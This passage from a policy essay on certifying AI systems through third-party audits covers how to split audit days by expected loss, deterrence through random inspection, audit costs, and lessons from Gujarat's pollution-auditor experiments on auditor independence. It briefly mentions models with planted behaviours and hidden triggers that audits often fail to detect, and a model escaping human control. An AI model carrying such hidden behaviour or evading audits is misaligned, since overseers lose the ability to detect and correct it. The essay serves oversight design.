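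The PCAOB warns that the model isn't a complete formula. It treats the risks as independent, and it assumes that an auditor who picks the right record will judge it correctly. The second assumption is often wrong for AI. The automated check on the coffee brand's ordering agent passed 100 conversations in which people found 23 defects, and a bigger sample wouldn't have corrected the check's misjudgments.

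The model also gives every failure the same weight, whether a customer waits an hour for a human or a thief takes £5,000. The auditor therefore needs to know how much harm each failure would cause.

### Dividing 30 days among three modules

Suppose an undetected failure would cost £100,000 for manipulation, £100,000 for improper refunds and £50,000 for handover. Multiplying each cost by the module's two probabilities in the table gives the expected loss if nobody audits that module. This is 0.50 × 0.80 × £100,000 = £40,000 for manipulation, £10,000 for improper refunds and £2,500 for handover.

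Audit work brings diminishing returns, because the auditor finds the obvious faults first. A simple way to describe this is:

expected loss left in a module = L × exp(−k × days)

L is the expected loss without an audit, and k measures how fast the auditor finds problems. With k = 0.2, each day of auditing removes about 18% of the remaining loss, so the loss halves every three and a half days. The formula assumes that the retailer fixes what the auditor finds.

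The best plan is to spend each hour on the module where it reduces loss the most. The auditor therefore starts with manipulation, and takes about seven days to reduce its loss from £40,000 to £10,000. The auditor then divides the next 14 days equally between manipulation and improper refunds, which brings the loss from each down to £2,500. Handover is worth auditing only after that, and the three modules share the last nine days.

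The same answer comes from a short calculation. An extra hour removes loss at a rate of k × L × exp(−k × days). If that rate were higher in one module than in another, the auditor could do better by moving an hour to the first, so under the best split the rates are equal. Since k is the same everywhere, the loss left must also be equal. Call it R, in thousands of pounds. A module then needs ln(L/R)/k days, and the three have to add up to 30:

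[ln(40/R) + ln(10/R) + ln(2.5/R)] / 0.2 = 30

This gives R³ = 1,000 × exp(−6), so R is about 1.35.

| Module | Expected loss without an audit | Best share of 30 days | Detection probability | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to manipulation | £40,000 | 16.9 | 97% | £1,350 |
| Few improper refunds | £10,000 | 10.0 | 86% | £1,350 |
| Handover to a human | £2,500 | 3.1 | 46% | £1,350 |

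This allocation leaves a total expected loss of about £4,100, compared with £7,100 if each module gets ten days. A module with four times the expected loss of another gets about seven more days, rather than four times as many, because each extra day of auditing reduces the loss by less than the day before.

With only 20 days, the auditor should spend 13.5 on manipulation and 6.5 on improper refunds. Handover gets no time until the budget reaches about 21 days.

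The same reasoning applies to the audit budget. If an auditor's day costs £1,000, the auditor should stop once another day would remove less than £1,000 of expected loss. On these figures, that happens after about 14 days. The other 16 days of a 30-day audit would cost £16,000 and remove only about £8,400 of expected loss. The right budget depends heavily on whose losses count. A retailer might count only its own money, but a customer locked out of an account also loses something. For a frontier developer, most of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people, so a budget based on the developer's own losses would be much too small.

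Real audits differ from the formula in their first days. An auditor may spend the first two days getting passwords and learning where the files are, so three days on handover could achieve very little. A scheme can deal with this by setting a minimum visit length or by auditing small modules every second year for twice as long.

Auditors also drift towards easy work. Brundage and colleagues warn that they can end up examining what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk, often without meaning to. Training certificates, for example, are easy to check, and it is clear when the check is finished. Writing down the estimated losses before the audit makes it harder to spend too much time on such checks.

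### Random checks and deterrence

The 20-day plan has a serious weakness. If the retailer learns that nobody will audit handover, it can save money by not staffing the night shift. The estimated 10% chance of failure assumed that the retailer expected an audit, so it won't hold if the retailer knows handover won't be audited.

Moving two of the 20 days to handover avoids this and raises the expected loss only from about £7,900 to £8,300. If the certainty of neglect quadrupled the loss from handover, leaving the module out would cost the retailer and its customers £15,400.

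The certifier doesn't have to visit every small module each year, because a known chance of a visit may be enough. A company that is thinking only about money will comply if:

inspection probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose the empty night shift saves £10,000, an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing it, and losing the certificate would cost the retailer £200,000. If the certifier inspects one time in ten, the retailer's expected loss equals the saving, since 0.1 × 0.5 × £200,000 = £10,000. At any higher rate, the retailer would lose money on average by cheating. The certifier can publish the odds of inspection but should draw the modules in secret. For modules that rely on records, it can announce the draw once the period has ended and it has the rotas.

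Frequent inspections can only partly make up for poor detection. With the same gain and penalty, an inspector who notices the problem only 10% of the time has to visit every second year on average, and if the detection rate is below 5%, even constant inspection doesn't deter. On the hardest models with planted behaviours, the auditing agent succeeded in about 22% of runs. At that rate, the chance of inspection would have to be at least 23% a year.

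Small penalties cause the same problem. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation. If the yearly audit has a 50% chance of exposing a shortcut, and the state always seeks the maximum, the fine deters only shortcuts worth less than $500,000. A developer with billions in revenue might gain more than that by releasing a model a day early, although bad publicity could cost it more than the fine. Penalties of any size also can't deter violations that a company doesn't know about.

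Random checks are also a poor way to find the worst offenders. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more, which the researchers attributed to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while a plant it expected to be among the dirtiest might get ten visits. In the researchers' simulations, visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

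This supports spending most of an audit on the modules with the largest expected losses. But the regulator's information about pollution was also poor, and better monitoring would have cut emissions. An auditor who checks only the modules already suspected of problems never learns which of the others are just as bad. This is another reason to spend a small share of the audit, perhaps a tenth of the time, on modules chosen at random.

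### What audits cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of auditing a frontier developer at each of their four assurance levels, "with very high uncertainty":

| Level | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit of a few weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more for an audit of several months |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year |

They expect automation to bring these costs down, but think auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

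A $1 million audit would cost even the smallest developer that Illinois covers only about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Government testing would cost far more. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from a US think tank, estimates that an enlarged federal centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and then $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The comparison is rough because that centre would also do research and advise the president in emergencies.

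For the largest developers, the audit fee is probably a smaller obstacle than finding enough qualified auditors and giving them a reason to report bad news. The best evidence on auditors' incentives to report bad news comes from factories.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

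Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some people said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which they picked at random for the new rules:

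- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

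The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants too. For particulates, a common form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to draw scrutiny. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

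The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Some false reporting continued, with auditors under the new rules putting 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

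The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor. With re-checks alone, an auditor who wanted repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient, and random assignment alone wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the work. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect.

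The reform had no clear effect on whether plants submitted audits. About 30% submitted none in the first year, and some of these claimed to be exempt. New York's hiring law has a similar gap.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The incentives in AI auditing look much like the old ones in Gujarat. The six companies in the White House accord will each hire their own auditor, and nothing in the accord stops them from picking a lenient one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) also calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones on price. An established auditor would benefit from such rules, but Gujarat shows that the danger is real.

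All four reforms could work with little change for a certificate like the refund agent's. The scheme could charge each retailer a standard fee, assign an auditor by lot, and have a second laboratory repeat one audit in five. An auditor who cut corners for 15 clients would have about a 4% chance of escaping every re-check (0.8^15 ≈ 0.04). The second laboratory would need a saved copy of the audited version, because the retailer might update the agent before the re-check.

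The case for paying auditors for accuracy is weaker for frontier developers. A chimney's emissions have a true value, and a second engineer with the same equipment should get nearly the same number. But when two evaluators disagree about whether a model might escape human control, nobody can say which one is right. Paying for accuracy would then reward auditors for agreeing with whoever does the re-check, and discourage unusual judgements that might turn out to matter. A scheme could still re-check the measurable parts, such as whether the auditor ran the promised tests and graded them correctly.

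Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. Dozens of firms took part in the Gujarat experiment, but few organisations can audit a frontier model in depth. Moving auditors between developers would also increase the risk that secrets leak.

Gujarat differs from AI auditing in two further ways. Its auditors knew how to measure pollution but often didn't, while an honest, well-paid AI auditor may still miss a hidden trigger because the methods aren't good enough. Gujarat's regulator also punished offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of the plants, so an honest report had consequences. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply in other industries.

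The diagnosis seems the part most likely to carry over. The old system produced false reports because clients chose and paid their auditors, even though the auditors were qualified, could serve a client only for a limited time and faced severe penalties on paper.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Accreditation is one response, and California's register of auditors is a step towards it. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and speciality endorsements, so that a firm could qualify to audit security but not biological risk. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke a firm's accreditation. That body could do the job of Gujarat's engineers if it repeats some of the audit work rather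 than only reading the files.

Other proposals concern the evaluator's relationship with the client. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that payment shouldn't depend on the findings. It also calls for each company to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. These conditions are sensible, but they would leave much of Gujarat's problem in place, because a developer could still pay a fixed fee one year and hire a more lenient evaluator the next.

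In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that this would come to $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large US companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Even $10 million would pay for several AAL-2 audits a year. But if the contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes its audits can stop paying.

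The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with money from an industry fee. Of the current proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat reform. The proposal's main weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out. Lawmakers could change that by making participation compulsory or a condition of government contracts.

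Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, but only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-2, they ask for weaker protections, such as auditors who don't depend on one client for their income. Evidence from Gujarat suggests AAL-3 is too late to introduce this requirement. Auditors there falsified simple readings for fees of a few hundred dollars, and an AAL-2 contract is worth a million or more. Central payment is also much easier to arrange than the technical parts of AAL-3, so there is little reason to delay it until those are ready.

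### The numbers nobody has

The split of 30 days depended on expected losses and on how quickly an auditor finds faults. Nobody has measured either well for AI.

The retailer can use past refunds to estimate some of its losses, but the cost of a data leak that has never happened is harder to estimate. For frontier models, experts don't even agree on the main dangers, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). One expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe may be a thousand times another's.

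Small errors in the estimates do little damage. If the auditor's estimate for manipulation is twice the true value, that module gets only about two days too many. But if the true expected loss from handover is more than four times the estimate of £2,500, giving each module ten days would have worked better than following the calculation. A scheme that has no good estimates should therefore start fairly close to equal shares and move away from them as evidence comes in.

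Misjudging how hard faults are to find can be just as costly. Suppose attacks on the agent are much harder to find than the auditor assumed, so that k is 0.05 for manipulation and 0.2 for the other modules. The best split is then 24 days, 6 days and none, leaving an expected loss of about £17,600 instead of £4,100. The formula may also overstate the benefit of long audits. If a method cannot detect a fifth of the faults in the manipulation module, £8,000 of expected loss will remain however long the audit lasts, and the extra days would be better spent on a different method.

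Certifiers could collect some of these numbers themselves by planting known faults in copies of an agent, giving audit teams different amounts of time, and recording what each team finds. They could also have a second team re-check real audits. If the second team finds 20 faults and the first team had reported 14 of them, the first team's estimated detection probability is 70%. The true figure is probably lower, because neither team can count the faults that both missed.
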